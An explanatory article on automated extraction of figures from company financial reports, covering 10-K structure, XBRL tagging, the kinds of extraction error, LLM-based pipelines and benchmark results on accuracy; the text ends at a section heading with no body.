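# Automated information extraction from financial reports and its reliability for analysts and regulators

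## Financial reports, their data formats and the kinds of extraction error

Automated information extraction from financial reports uses software to turn company filings, mainly annual reports and earnings releases, into a dataset of amounts labelled by company, item and year. Data vendors long did this work with clerks and hand-written rules. Most new systems use a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text that can answer requests about a passage in words or structured data. An analyst who downloads the dataset sees a number without the page it came from, so a misread figure can be reused many times before anyone notices. How often errors get through depends on the model, the file format, the exact definition of the figure and the checks applied.

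### What an annual report holds

Most US public companies file their annual report with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form 10-K. The SEC's *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q* describes the order of topics, which SEC rules fix. Risk factors come early and are usually listed in order of importance. Later, in management's discussion and analysis (MD&A), executives explain in their own words the year's results, the company's cash position and the estimates behind the accounts. The audited financial statements follow. The chief executive and finance chief certify the report and an independent accountant gives an opinion on the statements, but the SEC does not vouch for their accuracy.

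Three of the statements contain most of the figures people want as data. The balance sheet lists what the company owns and owes on a single date. The income statement subtracts costs from revenue to give the profit for a period, and the cash flow statement shows the money that came in and went out in that period. Notes after the statements explain the totals and break them down, for example into debt by maturity, tax by type and sales by business segment.

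The statements are also linked, and software can use the links to check the figures it extracts. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026), which tests whether LLMs can spot inconsistent accounts, lists the main links. Assets must equal liabilities plus equity. Net income on the income statement must match the first figure in the operating section of the cash flow statement, and closing cash must match the cash line on the balance sheet.

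A report may also contain several figures that have nearly the same name. US companies may report "non-GAAP" measures, such as adjusted profit, if they show how these differ from the closest figure under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the US accounting rules. Many European annual reports include the parent company's own accounts after those of the whole group.

Analysts need all this as data to build valuation models and compare companies, and data vendors sell it to them. Regulators screen it for signs of trouble, and academic researchers run statistics on thousands of firms at once. The SEC provides some of it free in its *Financial Statement Data Sets*, which it updates quarterly. These contain the numbers from the face of companies' statements as filed, but the SEC warns that it cannot guarantee their accuracy and that they do not replace the filings. Ready-made datasets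 also have gaps. *Resolving the Missing Financial Data Crisis* (2026), which tests LLM extraction from 10-Ks, reports that missing data affects over 70% of firms and half of total market value, even though the filings themselves contain much of the information.

### One figure in PDF, HTML and XBRL

A PDF file records where characters sit on a page. It need not mark rows or columns, so software often has to infer them from the spacing. HTML, the format of most SEC filings, marks rows and cells but not what their contents mean, so nothing in the file formally links the words "in thousands" above a table to the numbers below. When software flattens the table into plain text, a number can be separated from its caption or lose the brackets that mark it as negative.

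XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language) attaches that missing information to each figure. Every reported number, or "fact", carries a tag that labels the accounting concept it reports. Tags come from a taxonomy, an official dictionary of tags and the relations between them. Each fact also names its unit and points to a context, which the SEC's *XBRL Glossary of Terms* defines as the information about company, period and segment that allows people to understand the number. The SEC's *Interactive Data To Improve Financial Reporting* (2009), the rule that made XBRL compulsory in the US, gives the example of a company with net sales of $1,000,000. The company's file must identify the 1,000,000 as net sales, the currency as dollars, and the company and period the amount belongs to.

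The table below does the same for an invented company, Brackwater Tools, which had net sales of $48.25 million in 2025.

| Part of the figure | Printed table cell | XBRL fact |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Row caption "Net sales" | Tag RevenueFromContractWithCustomerExcludingAssessedTax |
| Period | Column heading "2025" | 2025-01-01 to 2025-12-31 |
| Unit | Dollar sign in the top row | USD |
| Amount | 48,250 | 48250000 |
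| Scale | "(in thousands)" above the table | None needed: the amount is in full dollars |
| Rounding | Implied by "(in thousands)" | Decimals −3, meaning to the nearest thousand |
| Company | Cover of the report | The company's SEC identification number |

Early XBRL filings kept the tagged data in a separate file from the readable report. Inline XBRL, the current form, puts the tags inside the web page itself, so people and software can use the same document. *Inline XBRL Part 0* (2026), a primer from XBRL International, the consortium that maintains the standard, explains how the tags work. A scale setting turns a printed "12 million" into 12,000,000. Brackets and minus signs stay outside the tag, and a separate sign setting marks a negative value. The preparer sets the period in a data element called the context, separately from the date in the column heading, so a careless preparer can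 tag a figure with a different year from the one printed.

A figure can have different signs in the printed report and the XBRL data even when both are correct. Suppose Brackwater prints its spending on equipment as (3,120), with brackets to show a cash outflow. The usual tag for this item already means a payment, so the XBRL fact is a positive 3,120,000. A program that compares the two without accounting for this convention will report a false error.

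Tagging also involves judgement. A company that finds no suitable tag in the taxonomy creates its own, called an extension. *Improving the Completeness and Comparability of Segment Disclosures* (2026) cites earlier accounting research which found that extensions and differences in mapping can cause XBRL values not to match the filing they describe. Panda started with 50 large US companies and kept 43, because the others used non-standard taxonomies or lacked line items the test needed.

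### When tagged reports became compulsory

US bank regulators have required quarterly reports in XBRL since 2005. The SEC ran a voluntary programme from the same year and then phased in its 2009 rule by company size. The roughly 500 companies whose publicly held shares were worth more than $5 billion started with periods ending on or after 15 June 2009. Other large companies followed a year later, and everyone else in 2011. Companies tagged each note as a single block of text for the first year, then had to tag the individual amounts inside it. The SEC's *Inline XBRL Filing of Tagged Data* (2018) moved companies to the inline form. According to the SEC's *Inline XBRL* page, the tagged part of a 10-K now includes the cover page, the financial statements, the notes and information about the auditor. MD&A and risk factors remain mostly untagged, so people or software must read the text to extract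 data from them.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/815* (European Commission, 2018) sets out the European Single Electronic Format (ESEF), which uses Inline XBRL. The tagging rules apply to accounting periods starting on or after 1 January 2020, according to the ECCBSO, a committee of European central banks' company-data offices. ESMA (2026), the EU's securities markets regulator, states that listed companies publish the whole annual report as a web page and tag the group statements that they prepare under International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). This duty does not apply in the same way to the parent company's separate accounts. Elsewhere, adoption dates vary widely. The SEC's 2009 release already listed 20 countries, including Japan, China and the United Kingdom, that required XBRL or had voluntary or pilot programmes.

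The supply of tagged data could shrink in the US. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies file one half-yearly report in place of three quarterly ones. Companies that take the option would make two fewer tagged interim filings a year, according to XBRL International's *SEC proposes option for semi-annual reporting* (2026). In a second proposal that month, the SEC asked whether to exempt companies with assets of $35 million or less from XBRL in some or all reports (XBRL US, 2026). The legal scholar Georgiev (2026) calculates that the second proposal would also let about 81% of the US companies analysed leave risk factors out of their periodic reports.

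### The kinds of extraction error

An extraction is correct when it matches the report. If Brackwater misstates its sales and corrects them a year later, software that accurately copied the original figure made no extraction error. The examples below are invented and all come from Brackwater's 2025 report, with amounts in thousands of dollars unless stated otherwise.

- Scale error: the software misses the words "in thousands" and stores net sales as $48,250 instead of $48,250,000.
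- Sign error: a net loss, printed as (2,310), enters the dataset as a profit of 2,310.
- Wrong period: the software records 45,900, the 2024 figure in the next column, as net sales for 2025.
- Wrong scope: the user wants sales for the group, 48,250, and gets 31,400, the sales of the parent company alone.
- Concept error: total revenue of 48,610, which includes rent from a warehouse, goes in as net sales.
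- Omission: a note describes a $6 million bank credit line, and the dataset's field for credit lines is blank.
- Fabricated value: the report gives no figure for research spending, and the software returns 1,900.

Fabricated values, often called hallucinations, seem to be a minor problem in this setting, although they are the best-known failure of LLMs. *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds* (Lugo, 2026) describes a test on 5,000 annual reports in which most errors were misreadings of figures that the companies had disclosed. If anything, misreadings should worry users more, because a reviewer who searches the report for Brackwater's 48,610 will find it there, next to a plausible caption.

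Scale errors can be hard to catch, even though they make a company look a thousand times too small. Software that misses the heading giving a table's units tends to get every figure in the table wrong by the same factor, so the totals still add up, assets still equal liabilities plus equity, and the profit margin is correct. Only a comparison with something outside the table, such as last year's figure, reveals the error.

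Omissions are common where a value has no fixed place in a report. *Resolving the Missing Financial Data Crisis* tests four items chosen for where they appear. Cash appears in a table, credit facilities in prose, and short-term debt and research spending in either. Older extraction methods, which the paper calls brittle, miss values that appear in an unexpected section or a footnote.

Some cases do not fit neatly into these categories. For example, some companies do not report total liabilities under a separate tag, so Panda calculated the figure by subtracting equity from total assets. An LLM that did the same would return a correct number that might not appear anywhere in the report. Whether that counts as a fabricated value or a good answer depends on the instructions, so test designers need to decide this in advance for the test to be fair.

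### Precision, recall and tolerance

To score a system, testers compare its output with reference values that they take as correct. The two standard measures are precision, the share of extracted values that are right, and recall, the share of wanted values in the report that the system extracted correctly. If a report holds 30 wanted values and the system returns 28, of which 27 are right, precision is 27/28, or 96%, and recall is 27/30, or 90%. An omission lowers only recall, and a value invented for an empty field lowers only precision. A concept error lowers both, because the system has returned a wrong value and missed the right one. Many papers report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 93% in this example.

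An evaluation also has to define a correct extraction. *Method for Aggregating Unstructured Data Using Large Language Models* (2026), which compares two extraction pipelines on 45 financial documents, requires an exact match for identification numbers but allows a tolerance for sums of money, because a report often prints the same amount at two levels of rounding. Certent's *Duplicate Facts*, a help page for filing software, gives the example of a company that reports $200,909 from share sales in its cash flow statement and $0.2 million for the same item in a note. An exact-match test would mark one of these figures wrong, while a 1% tolerance would accept both because they differ by less than half a percent.

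The same 1% tolerance would also accept Brackwater's concept error, because total revenue exceeds net sales by only 0.7%. A safer rule bases the tolerance on how the figure was rounded, so a number rounded to the nearest thousand may differ by at most a few hundred dollars.

### Why accuracy per field misleads

Vendors and papers often quote accuracy per field, but users tend to work with all of a company's figures together. If a system extracts 30 fields from each report, gets each one right with probability 0.99, and makes errors independently, the chance that all 30 are right is 0.99^30, or about 0.74. Roughly one report in four therefore contains at least one wrong value. At 95% accuracy per field, only 21% of reports would be free of errors. For 99% of reports to be entirely correct, the system would need about 99.97% accuracy per field.

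Extraction errors are not independent, and how they cluster affects how many reports are wholly correct. If 1,000 reports contain 30 values each, 99% accuracy means 300 wrong values. If all 300 were in ten unreadable reports, the other 990 reports would be wholly correct. If they were all in one field, such as short-term debt, 300 reports would each have one error and only 700 would be wholly correct. So 99% field accuracy can mean that anywhere from 70% to 99% of reports are wholly correct. *Method for Aggregating Unstructured Data Using Large Language Models* therefore measures errors by document as well as by field. Its critical error rate is the share of documents with at least one critical field wrong.

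Extraction errors are more common in some kinds of report than in others. Markelevich (2025), an accounting professor and co-author of the 5,000-report test, found more mistakes at larger companies and at those with more business segments. If 900 of the 1,000 reports are simple and the system gets 99.8% of their fields right, but it gets only 91.8% right in the 100 complex ones, the average is still 99%. About 86% of all reports are then wholly correct, compared with 74% if errors fell independently across all reports, but only about 8% of the complex ones are. Markelevich told Lugo that the larger companies are "the ones that users would likely be most interested in".

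## How an extraction system turns a report into data

Hollin Pumps, an invented company, had revenue of $12,345,000 in 2025. Its annual report prints this as 12,345 in an income statement headed "in thousands, except per share amounts". The 2024 figure, 11,870, is in the next column, and the rows below show cost of sales of (7,405) and gross profit of 4,940. An extraction system typically turns the printed number into a database entry in eight steps. It fetches the filing, recognises the text and tables, finds the right page, has an LLM fill in a fixed set of fields, converts scale and sign, matches the figure to a tag, tests the result and stores it with its source. A mistake at any step can pass through all the later ones.

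Older systems extracted data with hand-written rules, mostly regular expressions, which are text search patterns. *Resolving the Missing Financial Data Crisis* rebuilds such extractors to compare them with LLMs. Its rule for cash looks for "in millions" to set the scale, skips four-digit numbers that could be years, and rejects a match if "restricted" or "beginning" appears in the 50 characters before it. Its F1 score was under 5% on 47 passages, although a data vendor's rules, refined over many years, would probably do better. BERT, an earlier language model trained to label words and numbers, scored zero on the same passages because it could not connect the year headings of a flattened table to the numbers below them.

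### From the filing to the right page

The system first downloads the filing from EDGAR, the SEC's public database, or from the company's website. Hollin may have several documents for 2025: the 10-K, an amendment that corrects it, and a glossier annual report for shareholders. The right choice depends on the use. In *LEDGER*, Moslonka, de Vitry and colleagues (2026) built a test set from 4,999 annual reports. To measure how share prices reacted to US companies' reports, they used the original 10-K and ignored amendments. An analyst valuing Hollin today wants the corrected figure instead.

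Form 13F, on which large investment managers list their shareholdings, has one type of amendment that replaces the earlier list and another that adds to it (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026, *NumTrace*). Software that confuses the two will drop holdings or count them twice. The system also has to determine which fiscal year "2025" refers to, because a company whose year ends in January may name it after either of the two calendar years it spans. A wrong guess produces a wrong-period error.

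Next, software turns the pages into text. It can read an HTML filing directly. For scans and complicated PDF layouts, it uses optical character recognition (OCR) or a model trained on page images, which writes out the words in reading order and rebuilds each table as rows and cells. Moslonka and colleagues kept a marker between pages so that later steps could give a page number. The parser in *FinixDoc* (2026) likewise produces one output per source page, splitting very large pages into regions and then joining the results.

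Recognition software now rarely misreads digits, but it often puts them in the wrong place. Moslonka and colleagues' reviewers graded only 81.5% of tables as correctly aligned. If the software merges Hollin's two year headings, its 2025 revenue of 12,345 can end up under 2024. If it joins a reference to note 5 to the number beside it, the dataset gets 512,345, which appears nowhere in the report. Losing a row leaves its data out, and losing the brackets around a negative number makes it positive. One defence is to store each number with its labels. Zhu and colleagues write out a table cell as its row label, column heading and number, so Hollin's revenue would become "Revenue | 2025: 12,345" and keep its meaning if software later split up the page.

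The system must then find the income statement, because revenue also appears elsewhere, for example rounded to $12.3 million in MD&A. Keyword search looks for headings such as "income statement" and fails when a company uses "statement of operations" instead. Semantic search uses a model to turn each page and query into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then picks the pages whose lists are closest to the query's. Moslonka and colleagues found that both methods often rank the right page too low.

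Many systems search short passages instead of whole pages, and a passage from a footnote may make no sense on its own. *IPO Finance Agent* (2026) tests LLMs on SpaceX's share-offering document, where searching plain fixed-size passages failed until the researchers added a short description of the surrounding document to each one. When the search misses the income statement, the system omits the figure or, worse, returns a plausible one with a different scope.

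### Filling in a fixed schema

The system now sends the page to an LLM with instructions and a schema, which lists the fields the answer must contain and the type of each one. Most schemas use JSON, a plain-text format for labelled data. Moslonka and colleagues used four fields: whether the model found the value, the value itself, its scale and its page. For Hollin, the correct answer marks the value as found and gives 12,345 as the value, thousands as the scale and 61 as the page.

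LLM providers offer a mode that enforces the schema through a technique called constrained decoding. An LLM writes its answer by choosing one token, or word fragment, at a time. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) explains that the provider turns the schema into a grammar that blocks any token that would break the format. If the value field accepts only a number, the model cannot write "about 12 million" there.

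Constrained decoding guarantees only the form of an answer. The numbers 11,870 and 4,940 would fit Hollin's value field as well as 12,345 does. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) scores format and content separately for this reason. The technique removed the format failures, but 13 answers were still wrong even when the scoring ignored capitals and punctuation. Strict formats may also make LLMs reason less well, as they did in research cited by *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026).

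A carelessly designed schema can cause errors by itself. If it requires a number for revenue and the page has none, the model has to make one up. A good schema therefore allows an explicit empty value to show that the model found no value. Ferguson and colleagues score an empty value differently from a field that the model left out.

Extraction can fail completely when the schema is very long. Ferguson and colleagues asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to fill in 369 fields from each of seven 10-K and quarterly filings, and none returned valid output for any filing. Across all their document types, the enforced mode lowered the share of valid outputs from 51% to 37%, partly because providers rejected some schemas outright. The models all date from 2025, so newer ones may do better, but a designer can avoid the problem by requesting one statement at a time.

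### Scale, sign and tag

The model returns the digits and the scale in separate fields, such as 12,345 and "thousands", and ordinary code multiplies them to get 12,345,000. Keeping them separate makes it easier to see which one was wrong. In Moslonka and colleagues' test, the open model Nemotron-3-Nano-30B got only 15% of figures right when it looked them up one at a time, because it kept returning the wrong scale. When it had to fill in all 31 figures under a stricter schema, the scale error largely went away and it found 65.5% of them.

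The heading on Hollin's table makes an exception for per-share amounts, so earnings of $0.42 a share must not become $420. Sometimes the scale is not on the page. Values on Form 13F are in thousands of dollars if the manager filed before 3 January 2023 and in dollars if later, so software has to apply the rule from the SEC's guidance. Software can also apply a scale where there is none. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 treated a JPMorgan pay table in dollars as if it were in thousands, and so reported $542 as $0.54 million.

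Code also converts the sign. Hollin's cost of sales, printed as (7,405), becomes a positive 7,405,000 if the database follows the XBRL convention.

If Hollin's 10-K contains Inline XBRL, the software can copy the tag that the company chose. For an untagged PDF or press release, it has to choose one itself. In *FinTagging*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) split this task into finding the number and linking it to one of more than 10,000 concepts in the US taxonomy. The LLMs they tested were good at finding numbers but struggled to link them.

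Similar accounting concepts are easy to confuse. When Zhu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ExxonMobil's current debt, it returned 4,892, which is only the long-term debt due within a year, instead of 4,955. *Reclassified to Conform* (2026), which describes a way to track line items across yearly filings, treats a tag assigned by a model as weaker evidence than one chosen by the company. A dataset should therefore record whether the company or a model chose each tag.

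### Checks and storage

Before accepting the figure, the system applies validation rules. For Hollin, the digits "12,345" must appear on page 61, revenue less cost of sales must equal gross profit, and the change from 2024 must be plausible. The subtraction works (12,345 − 7,405 = 4,940), but it would also work if the software had copied the whole 2024 column by mistake (11,870 − 7,190 = 4,680). The system can catch that error by comparing the figures with last year's report, which gave revenue of 11,870 for 2024.

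XBRL makes some checks easier because a filing can specify how its figures add up. *FinAuditing* (2025) uses these relations to test LLMs, which must find a reported value and then calculate what it should have been. A plain PDF doesn't include these relations, so the system has to infer which rows belong to which total. If it gets that wrong, a correct figure can fail the check.

A figure that fails a check may go back to the LLM for another attempt or on to a human reviewer. If it passes, the system stores it with its provenance. For each number, Zhu and colleagues keep the document, the exact character positions, the meaning that the model gave the number and any calculation behind it. Hollin's record might look like this:

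| Field | Stored entry |
|---|---|
| Filing | Hollin Pumps, original 10-K for 2025, SEC filing number |
| Concept | Total revenue, with the company's own tag |
| Period and scope | 1 January to 31 December 2025, whole group |
| Printed text | "12,345" |
| Scale | Thousands, from the table heading |
| Value | 12,345,000 US dollars |
| Position | Page 61, first and last character |
| Method | Model, prompt version and date of the run |
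| Checks | Gross profit adds up; 2024 column matches last year's report |

Errors can still enter when the system stores the extracted values. A record may hold the right value but the wrong page number, so a reviewer who follows the link cannot confirm the value. If a newer model reprocesses the report and overwrites the old entry, an analyst may not be able to explain why last month's valuation used a different number.

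### A real pipeline: Infinity-Parser2

Infinity-Parser2 is an open-source model that converts page images into structured text. The INF Team's *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (July 2026) describes a pipeline that uses the model to extract the balance sheet, income statement and cash flow statement from annual reports several hundred pages long.

After the model has converted every page, two searches look for the three statements. Keyword search matches headings such as "Consolidated Balance Sheet" in English and Chinese. Semantic search finds statements with abbreviated or missing headings. The pipeline merges the two sets of pages, removes duplicates and passes them to an LLM, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The LLM copies every line into JSON, with its page, its caption as printed, the amounts for the current and previous year, and any note reference. It records the currency, unit and dates once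 per statement.

The pipeline then checks that subtotals match the rows that make them up, and that total assets equal liabilities plus mezzanine equity plus equity. Mezzanine equity consists of items between debt and equity, such as preferred shares that holders can redeem. A rule that left it out would raise false alarms for companies that have it. Neither check would catch a misread unit.

The INF Team also ran the pipeline with three rival parsers, leaving the search and the LLM unchanged. The pipeline had an F1 score of 95.75% with the team's own parser, Infinity-Parser2, and between 90.23% and 93.73% with the others. Infinity-Parser2 had an advantage because the team had trained it further on in-house financial tables. All four parsers did worst on income statements, where even Infinity-Parser2 reached only 89.5%. The rival parsers more often merged cells or broke up tables without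 ruled lines, and so attached amounts to the wrong dates.

The output keeps the amounts as printed and each company's own captions, so users still have to convert the amounts to a common scale and match the captions to a taxonomy before they can compare companies.

### The whole report, selected pages or a database

Some systems skip the page search and give the LLM the whole report. The reports in Moslonka and colleagues' collection average about 126,000 tokens, which fits within the context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) of many current models. The claim in *Stop Feeding AI Junk* (Steinmann and Huizar Moreno, 2025) that a typical 10-K is too long for even the most advanced models is therefore out of date. Using the whole report also takes less computing than it might seem, because the server can reuse its processing of the report for each new question. Moslonka and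 colleagues cut the work of reading the prompt by a factor of about 21 this way.

When the whole report is in the prompt, the model cannot miss a page because of a bad search, but the prompt also contains every figure that resembles the right one. If the schema is long, the model also has to handle many fields at once. In Moslonka and colleagues' test of four open models, the best, Qwen3.6-27B, found 91.4% of figures when extracting them one at a time and 77.2% when extracting all 31 in one pass. Ministral-3-14B fell from 87.9% to 41.4% and filled many cells with invented values.

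Retrieval sends the model only selected pages or passages, as the Infinity-Parser2 pipeline does. This uses fewer tokens and removes many distracting figures. *FinSAgent* (2026) compares retrieval with giving the model the whole document, using questions about company filings. In blind ratings of correctness, a strong model with the full 10-K scored 2.98 and the paper's own retrieval system scored 3.32. That system planned its searches in several steps, so a simple page search might not do as well. Retrieval also fails when the search misses a needed page. Zhu and colleagues found that six searches, each returning five passages, found everything needed for only 57% of their questions.

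The third option is to query a database of XBRL facts instead of reading the report. An LLM that can choose and use tools is often called an agent. Many agents connect to databases through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024. As *From SQL Generation to Tool Selection* (2026) explains, an MCP server gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts, and the model chooses which to use. For Hollin, the model might choose a tool called "get income statement" and fill in the company, the year and the scale. The server would look up the tagged fact and return 12,345,000.

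This route needs no table recognition or page search, and the answer can include the tag, period and filing behind it. However, the model may pick the wrong company, year or tool, and it will repeat any mistake in the database. If a general tool accepts any database query, the model must also work out which of several revenue tags to request. XBRL US (2026) built a connector that returns a filing's facts along with any data-quality problems logged for it, so the model has some warning of bad data. XBRL US calls the connector a demo and limits how much data it retrieves.

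Evidence for the database route is still limited. Savage, a vice president at XBRL US, which promotes the format, asked Claude for Johnson & Johnson's 2024 revenue by segment. Using ordinary web sources, Claude gave correct totals for the two main segments. With the XBRL database, it also gave revenue for smaller units and individual drugs. The test used one prompt about one company, and the web sources included Yahoo and Wikipedia, so it does not show what Claude would have done with only the 10-K.

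Mansouri, Pilla and colleagues (2026), in *Bypassing Document Ingestion*, ran a larger test with a database from the data vendor LSEG. Their system answered 69.7% of questions about company financials correctly. It did much worse at finding relevant material for other questions, many of which depended on text in the filing. A database makes sense as the first source for tagged figures in the main statements, but it cannot replace reading the document for untagged PDFs or for most of MD&A and the risk factors.

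### Extraction from narrative text

A statement such as "the pandemic closed two of our plants" has no row caption, unit or total, so the system needs another way to define the value and check it. *From Prompt to Variable* (Gun, 2026) describes one design, applied to 15,600 10-Ks from 2000 to 2025. The software sends each section to an LLM in pieces of up to 110,000 characters. The LLM returns three lists: risk factors, economic shocks that have already affected the company, and shocks the company expects to affect it.

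Each shock must have a label from a fixed list of 42 named events, such as Brexit or COVID-19, or a residual label for other economic events. Without the list, one response might use "pandemic" and another "coronavirus", and a researcher could not count them together. The list also lets the software check dates and delete any record whose event began after the year of the filing.

Every record must also include a verbatim quotation from the filing so that its source can be traced. The software shortens long quotations and checks each one against the filing. If there is no match, it looks for a matching clause of at least eight words, and then for a sufficiently similar sentence, which it stores in place of the model's version. This can save a record whose quotation contains a small copying error, but it can also change the quotation's meaning, for example if the closest sentence lacks a "not".

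The acceptance rule can discard data that the LLM extracted correctly. In a filing by Skyworks Solutions, four of 32 risk-factor quotations failed because they were split across bullet points. Gun's original pipeline then rejected the entire response, including a valid record of an economic shock. A researcher who treated the missing record as a zero would wrongly conclude that Skyworks had reported no shock.

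A system can also miss data by reading only some sections of a report. Unified Western Grocers discusses compliance with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, a 2002 law on company accounts, in its risk factors but gives the related $1.3 million expense in MD&A, so a system that reads only the risk factors will miss the expense. Checking that a quotation appears in the report doesn't test whether the LLM labeled it correctly. If the LLM labels a genuine sentence about tariffs as Brexit, the quotation will still match.

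## Controlled tests on reported figures

Figures are easier to score than narrative because testers usually know the right answer in advance. In a controlled test, they choose a set of reports, fix the reference values, run one or more models and count the matches. Published results range from under 20% of values correct to over 90%, and much of that spread comes from differences in the task. Models do much better at finding one named figure in one report than at filling in a whole table, reading the notes or choosing an XBRL tag.

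### Frontier models on analysts' questions

The newest scores come from the *Vals Index* (2026) by Vals AI, a company that runs private tests of AI models. In the Finance Agent v2.1 test, a model works as an agent to answer the kind of question about company filings that an entry-level financial analyst might get. As of the 25 November update, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 69.5%, while Gemini 4 Neon scored 68.6% and GPT-6.2 Astra 60.7%.

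Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) describes the previous version of the test, whose final results date from 29 October. Each model answered 450 secret questions three times, with up to two hours per question. It could search EDGAR and the web, download and query pages, use a calculator and look up share prices. Three LLMs graded each answer against a list of checks. An answer scored zero if it failed a "dealbreaker" check, which covered a fact or number that a usable answer must get right. Other answers earned partial credit. Gemini 4 Argon had the best score on this measure, 65.40%. On a stricter measure, which counts only answers that pass every check, the best score was 55.79%.

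Vals AI's "general quantitative" questions are the closest to extraction. They require the model to find reported figures and do simple calculations with them, such as working out a growth rate or a leverage ratio. The best score on these questions was 81.8%. Scores were lower for work that draws on several companies' documents, such as comparing valuations across rivals (52.0%), and lowest for building a financial model (34.5%).

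Even the 81.8% score is for whole answers rather than individual fields. An answer may need several figures, and it can also fail because of bad arithmetic or a missing explanation. If a typical answer needed five figures and nothing else could go wrong, a model that got each figure right 96% of the time would score about the same (0.96^5 ≈ 0.82).

In one of the quantitative questions, using a neighbouring figure can reverse the conclusion. The question is whether Centene, a health insurer, had to pay rebates to policyholders in 2020 or 2025. US insurers owe rebates if they spend less than 80% or 85% of premiums on medical care, depending on the plan. In an answer that passed every check, Centene's 2020 ratio was 86.2%, based on medical costs of $86,264 million and premium revenue of $100,055 million. Centene also reports combined premium and service revenue of $103,800 million. A model that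 used this total would get 83.1% and wrongly place the company as a whole below the 85% line, although the two revenue figures differ by less than 4%.

Models are improving quickly on these tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from February 2026, scored 43.0% on Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2*, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 65.4% eight months later. Scores from different versions of the benchmark are not comparable. Claude Opus 4.7 led *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026) in May with 64.37% but scored 51.51% on v2. Vals AI replaced the simple retrieval questions, on which models did best, and narrowed the tolerance for rounding for that version.

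Gemini 3.7 Flash ranked first on general quantitative questions but seventh overall, so the overall leader is not always the best choice for figures. MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 56.3% overall and cost about $0.07 per question, while Gemini 4 Argon cost $4.38 per question.

Vals AI offers a separate set of 450 questions for license, so it has a commercial interest in the test, though no obvious stake in which data format or vendor does best. It keeps the test questions secret, which prevents developers from training models on them but also prevents outsiders from checking the reference answers.

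### Plain text, HTML and XBRL

Farr, Johnson, Markelevich and Montecinos directly tested the effect of file format in the study that Lugo describes. They drew a random sample of 5,000 annual reports filed on EDGAR between 2014 and 2023, gave an LLM the data as plain text, HTML and XBRL, and asked it for 26 accounting measures, such as total assets and current income tax expense. The table combines the overall error rates from Lugo with the breakdown in Markelevich (2025). The last row is the overall rate minus the scale errors.

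| Share of values wrong | Plain text | HTML | XBRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All measures | 18.24% | 15.75% | 9.19% |
| Measures in the main statements | 16.99% | 14.70% | 9.46% |
| Measures in the notes | 29.19% | 28.45% | 7.37% |
| Scale errors | 8.16% | 5.81% | 0.11% |
| All other errors | 10.08% | 9.94% | 9.08% |

If every report had all 26 measures, a user would get an average of 4.7 wrong values per report from plain text, 4.1 from HTML and 2.4 from XBRL.

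Nearly all of XBRL's overall advantage comes from avoiding scale errors. XBRL stores amounts in full dollars, so the model doesn't have to apply a heading such as "in thousands". Without scale errors, the three formats are within one percentage point of each other. A system that reads HTML might therefore come close to XBRL on the main statements if the model returned the digits and the scale in separate fields.

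The model got 28.45% of the measures in the notes wrong with HTML, but only 7.37% with XBRL. Scale errors probably cannot explain a gap that wide. A likely reason is that the model has to find the right table among dozens of pages of notes, while an XBRL fact comes with its label attached. Judging from the overall error rates, only about one in ten tested values came from the notes, so those rates hide the gap. Someone who wants tax or debt details from HTML filings can expect an error rate closer to 28% than to 16% from a model like the one tested.

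Fabricated values stayed under 2% when the model had the filing. Errors increased with size, the number of business and geographic segments, and the score on an index of accounting complexity.

Neither Lugo nor Markelevich explains why 9% of values were still wrong with XBRL. Some of these errors may come from the reference values. Markelevich writes that the team used commercial databases, presumably to supply the correct answers, and vendors often adjust a company's figures to fit their own standard definitions. If so, a model that copied the tagged figure exactly could still be marked wrong. The model may also have picked the wrong fact, since one filing can hold many facts with the same tag for different years and segments. The team could separate these explanations by checking a sample of the errors against the filings by hand.

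The study's results were public by July 2025, so its main model dates from mid-2025 or earlier. Markelevich describes it only as an "untrained LLM", which probably means the team used it without further training. Current models may well do better, but users should not assume so. When the team repeated the analysis with a newer version of Google's Gemini, the model made more mistakes in some areas, especially with HTML filings.

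Markelevich's summary appeared on the website of XBRL US, which promotes the format, but the finding on scale is still believable because the mechanism is simple. The comparison omits the database method described in the previous section, in which ordinary code looks up the tagged fact.

### Tests run by a data vendor

Daloopa, which sells data extracted from company reports, published *An Open Source Benchmark to Measure LLM Accuracy in Financial Retrieval*. The benchmark includes 170 companies whose fiscal year differs from the calendar year, which makes models more likely to give figures from the wrong period. Claude answered 88.2% of the questions about these companies correctly when it could query Daloopa's database through MCP. The next best general model answered about 42.4% correctly.

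In Daloopa's benchmark, some models calculated a figure that a company had already reported, which adds a chance of error and may give a slightly different result. Others misplaced a decimal point or got the sign wrong. Gemini misinterpreted questions most often. Claude declined to answer most often, and when it did answer it was right about 53% of the time. One error category covers cases where a model interpreted an ambiguous question differently from Daloopa's labelling instructions. A user might have accepted some of those answers, so the scores depend partly on how carefully Daloopa worded its questions.

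According to the trade publication A-Team Insight, Daloopa tested three agent systems and found that they reached about 90% accuracy with a structured database, up to 71 percentage points higher than with web search alone. This implies that one of them answered only about one in five questions correctly using web search alone.

Daloopa has an interest in this result, and web search is a weak baseline to compare its database with, since a search may return news stories, summaries on finance sites or a filing for the wrong year. A fairer test would give the same agent the original filing or the SEC's free XBRL data. In the study by Farr and his colleagues, a model that had the filing in HTML got 84% of values right. On Vals AI's general quantitative questions, agents that could search EDGAR scored up to 81.8%. The questions differ from Daloopa's, so the scores are not directly comparable, but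 they suggest that much of the 71-point gap comes from making the agent find the source on the open web.

The source of the reference values also matters. If they came from the same database that the agent queried, the test would count any extraction errors in it as correct answers. It would measure only whether the agent picked the right entry. A buyer who wants to know whether the entries match the filings would need an audit against the filings.

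### One figure or thirty-one

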